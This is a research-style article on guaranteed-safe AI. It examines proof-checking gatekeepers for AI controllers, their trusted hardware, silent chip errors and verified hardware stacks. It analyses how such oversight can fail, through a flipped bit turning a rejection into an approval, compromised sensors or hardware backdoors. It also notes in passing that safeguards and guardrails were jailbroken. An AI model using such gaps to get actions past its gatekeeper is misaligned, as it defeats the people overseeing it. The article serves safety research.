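# Is hardware the weakest link in guaranteed-safe AI?

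## What a safety guarantee assumes, including about hardware

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a mathematical guarantee about their behaviour. The guarantee may be a proof that the system stays within stated limits, or a proven upper bound on the probability that it leaves them. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) introduced and defined the family in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that current practice relies on testing, which can expose a fault but cannot show that there is none. They note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

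Computers have to produce a safety guarantee and act on it, so a proof about software holds in practice only while the chips running it work correctly. Some researchers therefore want proofs about the chips too. Whether that is a good use of effort depends on the other parts of the assurance chain, which is everything that must hold for a proven guarantee to be true of the system in use. Besides the hardware, the chain includes the program that checks the proof, the formal statement of what counts as safe, and the mathematical description of the world that the proof relies on.

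### A gatekeeper for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a research programme for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The programme was planned around a gatekeeper, a safeguard that checks proofs about an AI system's behaviour and keeps the system within agreed limits. One suggested use was balancing an electricity grid.

Suppose an AI controller reads the grid's sensors every five minutes and proposes an action, such as raising the output of a gas plant or drawing on a battery. The proposal first goes to the gatekeeper. If the gatekeeper can confirm a proof that the action is safe, the command goes to the grid. Otherwise, a backup controller takes over, which performs less well but is easier to prove safe.

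The gatekeeper needs the same components that Dalrymple and colleagues use to define the whole family. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. In this example, it consists of equations for how the grid's frequency responds to supply and demand, with ranges for what the weather and the customers may do. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. It might require that the probability of the frequency leaving a permitted band around 50 hertz in the next hour stays below one in a million. The verifier is a program that checks whether the AI, or its proposed action, meets the specification relative to the world model. In Dalrymple's plan, the verifier checks a certificate, which typically states that if condition A holds of the system at time t₀, then the probability that condition B holds at time t₁ lies within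 a certain range.

The definition makes a demand on each component:

- The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier must deliver something quantitative, such as a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that provably converges as computation grows.
- The world model should cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. If nobody knows how fast demand can climb on a cold evening, the model should admit every plausible rate, and the proof has to work for all of them.

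Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formal version. A policy π is a rule that picks the next action from past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may follow. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that value. A guaranteed-safe system is a tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩ in which the value V returns for π and m falls in a permitted set.

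No symbol in that tuple represents hardware. The policy is a mathematical function and the verifier is an algorithm, yet Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to cover the AI together with "other physical, hardware, and software components". The calculation can include hardware only as part of m. Otherwise, the hardware's behaviour is an assumption made outside the calculation.

### The guarantee is a conditional

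The grid operator's guarantee has four conditions. If the world model covers what the grid actually does, the specification captures what people mean by a safe grid, the verifier accepts no false claim, and the machines work as assumed, then the probability of harm is at most p. The proof establishes that this conclusion follows from the conditions, but not that the conditions hold. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) makes the same point about a related scheme, in which an AI agent's actions carry cryptographic proofs. Such a proof shows that an action satisfies the encoded predicate, but leaves open whether the predicate reflects safety, the law or anyone's ethics.

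These conditions limit what the operator can claim. Suppose the proof shows that the probability of harm is at most p while all of them hold, and let q be the probability that at least one fails. Even if every failure led to harm, the total probability of harm would be at most p + q. If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the operator can claim only a bound of about one in a hundred, and a tighter proof would barely change it.

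Security engineers use the term "trusted computing base" for the hardware and software that a proof assumes to be correct. A well-documented example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs apart from one another. The paper *seL4* presents a proof that the kernel's C code implements an abstract specification, assuming that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are correct. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct for some processor architectures, because an automatic tool now verifies its output. The proofs still assume that about 340 lines of ARM assembly, some 1,200 lines of boot code and the hardware are correct.

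Much of a proof's value lies in providing a short list of assumptions like this one. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) describe a formal guarantee as valuable because it concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions, so a reviewer can ignore large parts of the code. The seL4 developers advise readers who worry about the proof to focus on those assumptions, which they consider much more likely to cause problems than a mistake by the proof checker.

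For AI, the main attraction is that the AI itself can be left out of the trusted components. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves properties of the boundary around an AI agent without trusting the model, its training or how it chooses actions. Its trusted base consists of the boundary policy, the relations that tie the formal model to real events, the verifier and compiler for the Dafny programming language, and a small piece of connecting code. Hardware is not listed, though all of these items need a machine to run on.

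### Where hardware comes in

In the grid example, the first hardware to consider is the machine that runs the AI controller. If a chip there miscalculates, the controller might propose shutting down the wrong plant. This does little damage if a gatekeeper checks every action, because the proposal needs a proof like any other and will not get one if it is dangerous. The machine stays outside the trusted computing base as long as it can reach the grid only through the gatekeeper. *Containment Verification* explicitly assumes that every external effect passes through the modelled interface.

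Under Dalrymple's plan, engineers could instead prove the controller safe once, for all the conditions the model admits, and then let it run. The hardware running the controller would then matter a great deal, because the proof covers a mathematical function, while the grid receives whatever the chip computes. As a stretch goal, the plan includes a tool that would turn a neural network into an executable program, with high assurance that the program implements exactly the function the proof covers.

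Nothing else checks the output of the machine that runs the proof checker. Many errors there would be harmless, because the checker would reject a valid proof and the backup controller would take over, but a single wrong bit could turn a rejection into an approval. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that the core of their scheme's security depends on the hardware that checks proofs. They are reassured that checking is simple, since a verifier for the proof language Metamath needs only 300 lines of Python. But running that verifier also requires a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor, which are all part of the trusted computing base.

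Some AI systems already depend on a chip for their safety assurance. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) run an AI agent and its guardrail, a program that enforces safety rules, inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can sign a statement about which code it ran. Any user who trusts the processor can use the signed statement to check offline that a specific guardrail ran before the agent responded. Jin and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could still jailbreak the guardrail, in which case even a genuine signature would give no assurance of safety.

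The last point of entry is the sensors and actuators. A certificate begins with a condition on the state of the grid, but the gatekeeper has only sensor readings. If a frequency meter sticks at 50 hertz, the condition can appear to hold when it does not, and the gatekeeper then approves the wrong action even though the proof is flawless. A circuit breaker that stays closed after a command to open also undermines the guarantee, because the grid does not change as the proof assumed. Tegmark and Omohundro single out sensors and suggest checking several against one another, since an attacker might hack a single camera and alter its video stream.

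A stuck meter is both a hardware failure and an error in the world model. The same holds for processors. Murray and van Oorschot stress that even a formal model of an instruction set, the published description of what each machine instruction does, is an idealisation. Their example is row-hammer, an attack in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows. The usual formal model assumes that a cell changes only when it is written to. A proof built on that model remains mathematically valid during a row-hammer attack, but it no longer describes the machine.

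Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple rule for how this sort of doubt affects the result. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then a policy that provably satisfies its specification over n steps will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts every five minutes takes 105,120 steps in a year, so with ε at one in a million the bound is about 0.90. The formula is the same whether a step goes wrong because demand exceeded its modelled range or because a processor added incorrectly.

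People understand the chip better than the other things the guarantee makes assumptions about. Its maker publishes the instruction set and designs the product to follow it, whereas nobody publishes a specification of how customers will use electricity in a heatwave. Researchers can also test a formal model against real chips, as Fox and Myreen did extensively for ARM processors. Even so, Murray and van Oorschot note that ARM's manual labels some behaviour "UNPREDICTABLE", which leaves chip designers free to handle it as they like, and that the formal model almost certainly matches no real processor on those points.

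### Design errors, physical faults and attacks

seL4's proofs assume that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, runs within its operating conditions, and has not been tampered with. Each assumption rules out a different kind of failure, and each kind needs a different remedy.

A design error is a fault in a chip's logic, present in every chip made to that design. Running the gatekeeper on two identical chips and comparing their answers does not catch the error, because both chips give the same wrong answer.

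A physical fault occurs when a manufacturing flaw, ageing or radiation makes one device depart from its design. The seL4 developers' example is a cosmic ray that changes memory at random. A second chip does help against such faults. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the standard calculation for redundant parts: if two components each fail with probability at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, then both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two chips that each err once in a thousand runs would err together about once in a million.

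An attack is carried out by a person, or perhaps another AI. It may exploit the chip's design, as Spectre did with processors that guess which instructions come next and execute them early. It may cause a physical fault, as row-hammer does. It may also begin in the factory. Tegmark and Omohundro describe a hidden capacitor that opens a back door once a rare instruction has charged it. Because an attacker picks the moment and can target both of the operator's chips at once, average failure rates are a poor guide to this risk, and the calculation for independent failures does not apply.

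### What "weakest link" can mean

Tegmark and Omohundro borrow a lock-picker's maxim, "Security is only as good as its weakest link". In that sense, the weakest link is the one an attacker would find easiest to exploit, even if it rarely fails by itself. A meter in an unguarded substation might run correctly for decades and still be the easiest part of the grid to corrupt.

People also use "weakest link" to mean the link most likely to fail. The probability q that some condition of the guarantee fails is at most the sum of the failure probabilities for hardware, verifier, specification and world model. The weakest link in this sense is the largest term in that sum. For someone with a budget, though, the useful quantity is the marginal return, meaning how much the next unit of effort reduces total risk.

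A hypothetical example shows how these senses can give different answers. Suppose the grid's world model has a 5% chance of failing in a year and its hardware has a 0.1% chance. The world model is fifty times more likely to fail, and perfect chips would reduce the total risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if another million pounds of modelling would only lower the 5% to 4.95%, while the same money would eliminate the hardware risk, spending it on hardware would be the better use of the money. A count of past accidents shows only how often a link fails unprovoked, so judging any link also requires evidence of how easily someone could break it and how much further effort would improve it.

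In November 2025, ARIA stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow because it now expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced a broader toolkit instead, with uses including software and hardware verification. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the second version of the programme's thesis, adds that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme redirected £18 million meant for fine-tuning AI models to its tools, and shifted its emphasis to making society more resilient through verified software, hardware and infrastructure. By late November 2026, the programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, listed eight projects with a combined £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware.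 ARIA had also cancelled a planned funding round for cyber-physical applications, such as a grid controller.

The argument for extending proofs down towards the chip treats the weakest link as the one an attacker could exploit. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's call for cybersecurity proposals, argues that an attacker needs only one working series of exploits, so a defender has to close every way in, and that any layer beneath the verified one remains open to attack. The call leaves supply-chain compromise and physical side channels, such as leaks through a chip's power consumption, to other defences, and a proof that reached the chip's logic would not stop either.

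## How often chips compute wrongly

Chips also make errors without an attacker. Some faults crash the program, which alerts the operator. In silent data corruption, a chip returns a wrong result without signaling an error, and the program continues using it. In a gatekeeper, that could be the result of checking a proof.

### How a chip gives a wrong answer

Between one tick of a processor's clock and the next, signals pass through a chain of transistors, and at the tick the circuit stores whatever value has reached the end. If a path is too slow, the circuit stores a stale or half-finished value without flagging an error. A slightly malformed wire can leave a path with almost no time to spare. Such a chip may pass its factory tests and fail later, because transistors slow down with age and when the supply voltage dips, and heat also changes their timing. SIGARCH, a professional group for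 computer architects, traces the silent errors in data centres to chips that were defective when they left the factory, chips that became defective with age, and chips whose timing merely differs from that of other chips of the same design.

A neutron or cosmic ray can flip a stored bit in a memory cell or processor register, even if the chip has no defects. Engineers call this a single event upset. It usually leaves the device undamaged, and the error disappears when the program next writes to that location.

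Error-correcting memory stores check bits next to the data, typically eight for every 64 bits, which is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two. Arithmetic units rarely have an equivalent. If a multiplier returns 56 instead of 54 for six times nine, the memory calculates check bits for 56 and preserves the wrong number. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* that the basic technique for detecting corrupted storage hardly applies to processor instructions, because the system has no independent record of the right answer. In one of their cases, the faulty instruction was part of the checksum calculation itself, so intact data looked corrupt.

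### What the fleet studies found

Google and Meta both publicized the problem in 2021. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild et al., 2021) describes "mercurial" cores at Google, which pass the manufacturer's tests but later miscalculate occasionally. Because the defect may be in one specific component, a small change to a program can greatly alter how reliably it runs. Google reported a few such cores per several thousand machines. Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors among hundreds of thousands of machines, including one that miscalculated a file's size as zero and caused a database to lose files.

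Neither company gave an exact rate, but Wang and colleagues did, after testing more than a million processors in Alibaba Cloud's 28 data centres over 32 months. They used 633 test programs from the chip manufacturer, which also confirmed every faulty processor they reported. They found 3.61 faulty processors per 10,000, or about one in 2,800. Tests before the machines entered service caught 90% of the faulty processors. The remaining 0.348 per 10,000, or about one in 29,000, passed those tests and failed a later one. This lower rate is the better starting point for a gatekeeper, because its operator would presumably test a machine before relying on it.

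Both figures probably miss some defects, because Alibaba's engineers also found faulty processors that the test programs could not detect. SIGARCH gives a higher figure of about one in 1,000 across Meta, Google and Alibaba. The rate also varied widely by processor design, from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000 among nine designs at Alibaba, and newer designs were no better.

A defective processor may work correctly for days. Wang and colleagues studied 27 defective processors closely and found that errors in a failing test could occur hundreds of times a minute or only once in 100 minutes. Heat explained part of the variation. One processor failed one test only above 59°C, well within its normal range, and several days of testing at lower temperatures produced no errors. Another had a bad core that failed only when the other cores were busy, because they warmed it. Each round of regular tests takes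 months to cover the whole fleet, so a defective processor can stay in service for a long time.

Rubrik (2026), a data-security company, reported that a small share of its encrypted keys began failing their authenticity checks in about April 2024. Its engineers eventually traced the failures to a single multiplication instruction that sometimes returned the wrong answer on one cloud machine. They noticed the error because it made the check reject valid data, but an error that made the check accept invalid data would have set off no alarm.

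### AI accelerators and large training runs

SIGARCH notes that AI accelerators from Google and Meta and graphics processors (GPUs) from NVIDIA also corrupt data silently. Their corruption rates are much less certain than those of ordinary processors. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a paper about storing data reliably, says that operators of large AI training runs can expect a silent corruption every one to two weeks.

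The same paper gives an earlier comparison from Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Assuming a run of that size also had one silent corruption every one to two weeks, it would have had four to eight in the same period, or one for every 300 to 600 years of GPU time. The interruption log is a poor guide to silent errors because it records only failures that stopped the job.

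More recent work has mainly studied the effects of these errors. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) traced errors on real machines that had failed a cloud platform's tests, from single calculations to the quality of the trained model. It attributes most corruption in large training runs to latent defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) instead simulated faults in the individual logic gates of a data-centre GPU, for a total of three million simulator-hours. Faults in unprotected logic still caused silent errors. Some of these errors flipped several bits at once, and they tended to cluster among threads that execute the same instruction together. The simulation can show the pattern of the errors, but not how often a real GPU produces them.

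Training can absorb some corrupted computations. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that corruption may act like harmless numerical noise, but may also cause sudden jumps in the model's error or permanently alter its parameters. In experiments on language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, they limited the harm by detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the latest training step.

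Detecting wrong computations is the difficult part. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested a detector by corrupting values inside two small language models during training. When 100,000 values were corrupted, the detector caught 86% of cases in one model and 78% in the other. When only ten were corrupted, it caught 43% and 41%. It raised one false alarm in 1,628 training steps without corruption. One component of the detector repeated part of the model's calculations and compared the results, which caught every error injected directly into that part. Repeating a calculation worked better than looking for suspicious numbers, but it requires doing the work twice.

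### The A320 recall

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down without command while cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries, according to the incident record on NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes files from the US National Transportation Safety Board. The aircraft diverted to Tampa.

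The suspected part was an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which helps control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency BEA, says the autopilot corrected the movement after four to five seconds and the upset probably occurred during a switchover between ELACs. If so, a spare computer was available, but passengers still felt the fault before the system recovered.

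Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls. *Responding to Space Weather (Solar Radiation) Vulnerability* (2025), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, calls the mechanism a single event upset. According to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*, Airbus asked airlines to update about 6,000 aircraft immediately. The European regulator, EASA, ordered airlines to make the change before each affected aircraft's next flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced that emergency order, describes the worst case as an elevator movement strong enough to exceed what the aircraft's structure can bear. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that about 550 US aircraft might need the fix, at three hours of labour each.

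The fix restored an earlier ELAC version. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* quotes Airbus's alert, which located the vulnerability in one model of ELAC hardware running software release L104. EASA likewise refers to a susceptibility introduced by a software update. Particles must have been striking these computers before the update too, so the earlier software evidently tolerated the strikes better. The number of dangerous commands depends heavily on the software, not only on the number of flipped bits.

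Investigators have not settled the cause of the JetBlue upset. EASA's directive calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. ICAO's paper says that solar radiation was elevated at the time. But Clive Dyer, a radiation expert at the University of Surrey, called that day's levels unremarkable in The Daily Beast's *JetBlue plane that suddenly plunged could have been hit by cosmic rays*, and suspected a cosmic ray from outside the solar system. A powerful solar storm arrived less than two weeks later. At the storm's peak, according to SIDC's *Single event upset*, the rate in aircraft memory may have reached around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte.

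### The chance of a false acceptance

For the power grid's gatekeeper, the dangerous event is that the proof checker receives a bad proof and accepts it. When defective machines are the cause, the probability is the product of two numbers:

P(false acceptance of a bad proof) = d × a

Here d is the chance that the check runs on a defective machine, and a is the chance that the defect then turns a rejection into an acceptance. Alibaba's figure for processors that failed after entering service gives d ≈ 3.5 × 10⁻⁵.

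The fleet studies did not measure *a*, so any value for it is an assumption. A small value seems likely because a checker compares each step of a proof with the permitted rules and stops at the first mismatch. An error can therefore cause a false acceptance only if it makes the invalid step look valid without crashing the program or spoiling another step. But *a* could be large if the defect affects the comparison instruction itself. The table shows a favourable and an unfavourable case.

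| Case | d, defective machines | a, rejection becomes acceptance (assumed) | One machine | Two independent machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ (Wang and colleagues) | 1 in 1,000 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Unfavourable | 10⁻³ (SIGARCH) | 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |

The grid's specification allowed a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the frequency band. The chance of accepting a given bad proof is almost 30 times smaller than that in the favourable case and 100 times larger in the unfavourable case. Most of the spread comes from a, so injecting faults into a running proof checker would reduce the uncertainty more than another survey of processors would.

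The risk of accepting a bad proof over a year depends on whether the checks run on one machine or many. Suppose the AI submits 1,000 bad proofs a year, about one in every hundred of its proposals, and that the unfavourable case holds. If the gatekeeper always uses the same machine, there is a 0.1% chance that the machine is defective, in which case it would accept about 100 bad proofs. If each check runs on a random machine in a large fleet, the expected number of false acceptances is the same, but the chance of at least one rises to about 10%. An operator who fears that a single bad command could black out the grid should therefore prefer a fixed machine.

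A better option is to run every check on two machines and act only if both accept. If the machines fail independently, their failure probabilities multiply, which gives the last column of the table. This adds some false rejections, because an error on either machine can now block a valid proof.

The calculation also assumes that the machines err independently. Companies tend to buy processors in batches, and Wang and colleagues warn that processors of the same type or batch may share vulnerabilities. If the second machine repeated the first one's error in an assumed 1% of false acceptances, the figure for the favourable case would become 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, nearly 300,000 times the figure for independent machines. Shared weaknesses would then account for almost all of the remaining risk, and a third identical machine would help less than a second one of a different make. Design errors and deliberate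 attacks can also cause identical machines to fail together.

Rerunning the check on the same core may help very little. In the Alibaba study, errors from a given processor and test program tended to flip bits in the same positions, and in some tests more than nine errors in ten followed a recurring pattern. A proof checker that runs the same instructions on the same data could well repeat its mistake. If we assume it did so nine times out of ten, the second run would lower the favourable-case figure only from 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁸. Moving to another core of the same chip may not help either, because in about half of the faulty processors the defect affected every core. A rerun on the same machine does work against a particle strike, provided the program reloads its code and data first, because a second particle is very unlikely to flip the same bit.

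### The machine running the AI

A large AI system may use thousands of chips, so it is far more likely to include a defective one than a gatekeeper running on one or two machines. Assuming GPUs fail in service at the same rate as Alibaba's processors, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would have a 43% chance of containing at least one defective chip.

Many of the resulting errors would be small. Neural networks calculate mostly with floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that holds the digits. Wang and colleagues found that errors usually affected the fraction. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, 80% of the errors changed the value by less than 5%. In 32-bit integers, 40% changed it by more than 100%. A proof checker works mainly with integers, memory addresses and comparisons, so a typical error there is more serious than one inside a neural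 network. Errors in the fraction tend to be larger in the 16-bit formats common in AI, which the study did not cover. One of them, bfloat16, stores only seven fraction bits, and flipping even the lowest can change a number by almost 1%.

Errors during training may produce a worse network, but they do not by themselves undermine a guarantee, because a proof about the finished network covers the weights training actually produced.

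Chip errors during operation matter most if engineers prove the controller safe once and then let it run without a gatekeeper. The proof could allow for a small error in every number, but a flipped exponent bit can change a value by many orders of magnitude. To catch such an error, the operator would have to run the whole controller on separate machines and compare the outputs, which takes far more computing than duplicating a small proof checker.

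## What verified hardware rules out and what it leaves

Comparing the outputs of two identical machines does not expose a design error, because both machines share it. The best-known example of such an error is the Pentium division bug. In 1994 the mathematician Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium processor occasionally gave wrong quotients. Its division circuit looked up intermediate values in a table, and five entries that should have been nonzero were zero. Every affected chip gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 when dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727.

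Testing was unlikely to find the error, which Intel estimated would occur in one of every nine billion random divisions. Two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, and a machine testing a billion a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. A proof covers every combination. The engineer states which quotient the circuit must return for arbitrary inputs and tries to derive it from the circuit's description, but the derivation fails at the empty entries.

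Hardware is verified when someone has proved that a chip's design implements its specification, usually its instruction set. A proof that covered the division circuit would have ruled out the Pentium bug. What else a proof rules out depends on what the specification includes and how close to the physical chip the proof extends.

### From the instruction set to the silicon

The top level is the instruction set, which Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Interaction Tree Semantics for RISC-V*, describe as a contract that compilers rely on and chip designers implement. RISC-V, an open instruction set, has an official formal version in a language called Sail. Software can translate this version into the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq), but nobody has verified the translation, so users have to trust it. Kan and Ertel instead wrote their version directly in Rocq and proved 131 lemmas about it, many of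 them about single instructions. They also ran RISC-V's official test programs on it and found places where they had misread the specification, which proofs based on the same misreadings would not have revealed.

AI systems run mostly on GPUs, where verification is at an earlier stage. *Full-stack verification is the new trend* (Fonseca, November 2026) lists an announcement by the start-up SF-Tensor that it was formalising PTX, NVIDIA's low-level GPU language, in the proof assistant Lean. NVIDIA's software translates PTX into machine code before a chip runs it, so a proof about PTX code applies to what the chip does only if the translation and the chip are both correct.

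The next level is the register-level design, which engineers write in a hardware language such as Verilog. It determines what every register holds after each clock tick. CHERIoT-Ibex is a small processor from Microsoft in which every pointer carries limits on the memory it can reach. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) used Jasper, a commercial tool, to prove that the processor's register-level design and its instruction-set specification, written in Sail, produce identical streams of memory accesses when they start in the same state.

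Most of their proofs used k-induction. The tool shows that a property holds for the first k clock cycles, and that whenever it has held for k cycles in a row, it also holds for the next one. The property therefore holds for runs of any length.

Ploix and colleagues found about 30 bugs. Four broke the rule that a program can never widen its own access to memory. In one of these, the bounds check subtracted the four-byte size of an access from an upper limit of zero. The result wrapped round to almost 2³², so the check allowed addresses far outside the pointer's range. They also found a memory-protection bug in the ordinary Ibex processor, which its developers had already tested extensively.

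The proof by Ploix and colleagues also has gaps. It assumes that memory responds within a fixed number of cycles and leaves out debug mode and memory bus errors. They also did not attempt conclusive proofs for the multiplication and division instructions, which they expected more specialised tools to handle. A division error like the Pentium's could therefore survive in this processor, although most of the design has a proof.

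Synthesis software then turns the register-level design into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. To check this step, engineers build a combined circuit called a miter, which feeds the same inputs to both versions and signals any difference in their outputs. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, searches for an input that triggers the signal. If it proves that none exists, the versions are equivalent, provided that the solver is correct and the tool interprets Verilog correctly. The check doesn't test whether the original design is correct, so a netlist that accurately reproduces a faulty divider will pass.

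Other software places the gates on the chip and routes the wires to produce a layout. Engineers extract the circuit from the layout and compare it with the netlist. They also add up the worst-case delays along each path to check that signals arrive before the clock ticks. The delays come from the manufacturer's measurements of its transistors and wires, so the calculation is only as accurate as those measurements.

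The last level is the manufactured chip, which engineers can test but not prove correct. The defective processors in Alibaba's data centres could all have come from correct designs.

### Theorems about whole stacks

A verified stack joins proofs about software to proofs about the processor underneath. When these proofs are separate, a compiler team and a processor team may each prove their work correct while making slightly different assumptions about the instruction set. If both proofs use the same formal model of the instruction set and combine into one theorem, that model is no longer part of the trusted computing base. An error in the model would do no harm, as long as the compiler and the processor both conform to the model as written.

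Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) used the theorem prover Nqthm to build an early verified stack, published in 1989. Each layer was an interpreter, a mathematical function that runs programs step by step. The central theorems showed that translating a program to the layer below, running it there and translating the result back gives the same answer as running it on the upper layer. A later version used the FM9001 processor, which the chip maker LSI Logic fabricated. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues note that CLI's programming languages lacked input and output, and that the stack could not run its own compilers.

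Lööw and colleagues overcame both limits. They designed a simple processor called Silver and connected it to the existing verified compiler for CakeML, a programming language. Their processor theorem has this form:

for every n there is an m such that the Verilog design after m clock cycles matches the instruction set after n instructions.

They combined it with the compiler's correctness theorem and a proof about each application. For a word-counting program, this proves that the Verilog design eventually halts and outputs the correct count, or only the beginning of that output if it runs out of memory. The theorem assumes that the program is in memory at the start, that the input is at most about 5 megabytes, and that the memory and other devices behave as modelled.

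The team ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure. They had to trust several components that the theorem didn't cover: the commercial tool that converted the Verilog, the FPGA itself, the memory, and a Python script that loaded the programs and handled text output. The script ran under Linux on a separate ARM processor.

Joining the proofs also exposed a mistake in the compiler's main theorem, which had included contradictory assumptions about how pointers are aligned in memory. A theorem with contradictory assumptions holds trivially, so it gives no assurance about any real machine. The team found the contradiction when they tried to prove that Silver met the assumptions, and it was easy to fix.

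The applications compiled for Silver include a proof checker, so this stack is the closest of the three to the core of a verified gatekeeper. But Silver is slow. It took about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds. At that ratio, a power-grid gatekeeper with five minutes per decision could run only checks that an Intel chip finishes in about a twentieth of a second.

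The Bedrock2 project at MIT produced a complete embedded system, a controller that switches a lightbulb in response to network commands, described in *The Verified IoT Lightbulb* (Chlipala, Erbsen and colleagues, 2020). The team first built it from a commercial RISC-V chip and conventional C code, then replaced the hardware and the software separately with verified versions. In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) represented the application, device drivers, compiler and processor as one mathematical object in Coq. They proved that any sequence of inputs and outputs the processor can produce is the beginning of a sequence that the specification permits. MIT CSAIL's *High-Assurance Hardware* describes the theorem's scope as "everything digital", which excludes the bulb and the physical behaviour of the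 chip. The group later applied the approach to a more demanding program, described in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024).

### Hickey's five-week chip design

Expert teams spent years on the landmark verified systems. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one person went from application code to a chip design ready for manufacture in five weeks. Hickey directed five long-running AI agents, all Claude models on consumer subscriptions. The agents wrote the proofs and all the register-level code, and no human reviewed the proofs. Hickey, who had helped build a proof system, focused on what the theorems should state and the main design decisions. Much of the five weeks went into number theory, while the compiler, a small multitasking system and the chip design took seven days.

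Different tools checked different links between the specification and the netlist:

- Lean checked the proofs that the generated design files met their specification.
- Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, used SAT to check that the Verilog going into the manufacturing software matched those files.
- Yosys also checked that the netlist matched the Verilog, and a miter covered the synthesis step.

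Lean could not check the later links because no public tool could import general Verilog into it, so anyone relying on the chain has to trust Yosys as well as Lean's small proof-checking kernel. Three different agents built the checkers, which disagreed twice before the agents reconciled them.

The Lean proofs covered less than a third of the processor's stored state. The design Hickey submitted on 10 August contained 902 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. Lean had checked the sources for 288 of these (31.9%), and the agents had written the Verilog for the other 614. The checked flip-flops were in three units that multiply and add numbers, and in the circuits attached to those units. The agents also wrote the RISC-V core, which executes the program's instructions. An equivalence check can show that synthesis preserved the behavior of the agents' code, but not that the code implements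 RISC-V.

This matters for a gatekeeper because a proof checker uses comparisons and jumps, which the core executes, to accept or reject a proof. An error in the core could make the checker accept a bad proof even if the chip's multiplication units were perfect.

Hickey later submitted a larger design with 1,468 flip-flops but gives no corresponding percentage for it. Layout software added about a quarter of the design's 11,212 logic cells to adjust signal timing and distribute the clock. No chip exists yet. The manufacturing service, which combines many people's designs in one production run, estimates delivery in May 2027. Hickey does not claim that someone without a background in formal methods could repeat the work.

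### A correct processor can leak secrets

Meltdown and Spectre, two families of attack disclosed in January 2018, worked on processors that followed their instruction sets. To save time, a modern processor starts executing instructions before it knows whether they are needed or permitted. If they aren't, it discards the results and leaves the registers as the instruction set requires. But the discarded work may have moved data into the cache, a small, fast memory, which makes later access to that data quicker. By measuring differences in access time, a program can infer information it has no permission to read.

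Instruction sets generally define the result of each instruction but not how long it takes, so a proof that hardware follows its instruction set can miss a timing leak. For example, the Silver theorem requires only that some number of clock cycles m exists for each number of instructions n, and it would still hold if m depended on a secret.

To rule out leaks, engineers must prove a property of pairs of runs. If two runs start in states that differ only in the secret, an observer who sees the outputs and their timing must see the same thing both times. MIT CSAIL's newer hardware language, Kôika, represents timing to the exact cycle, so engineers can prove that a design is protected against timing attacks.

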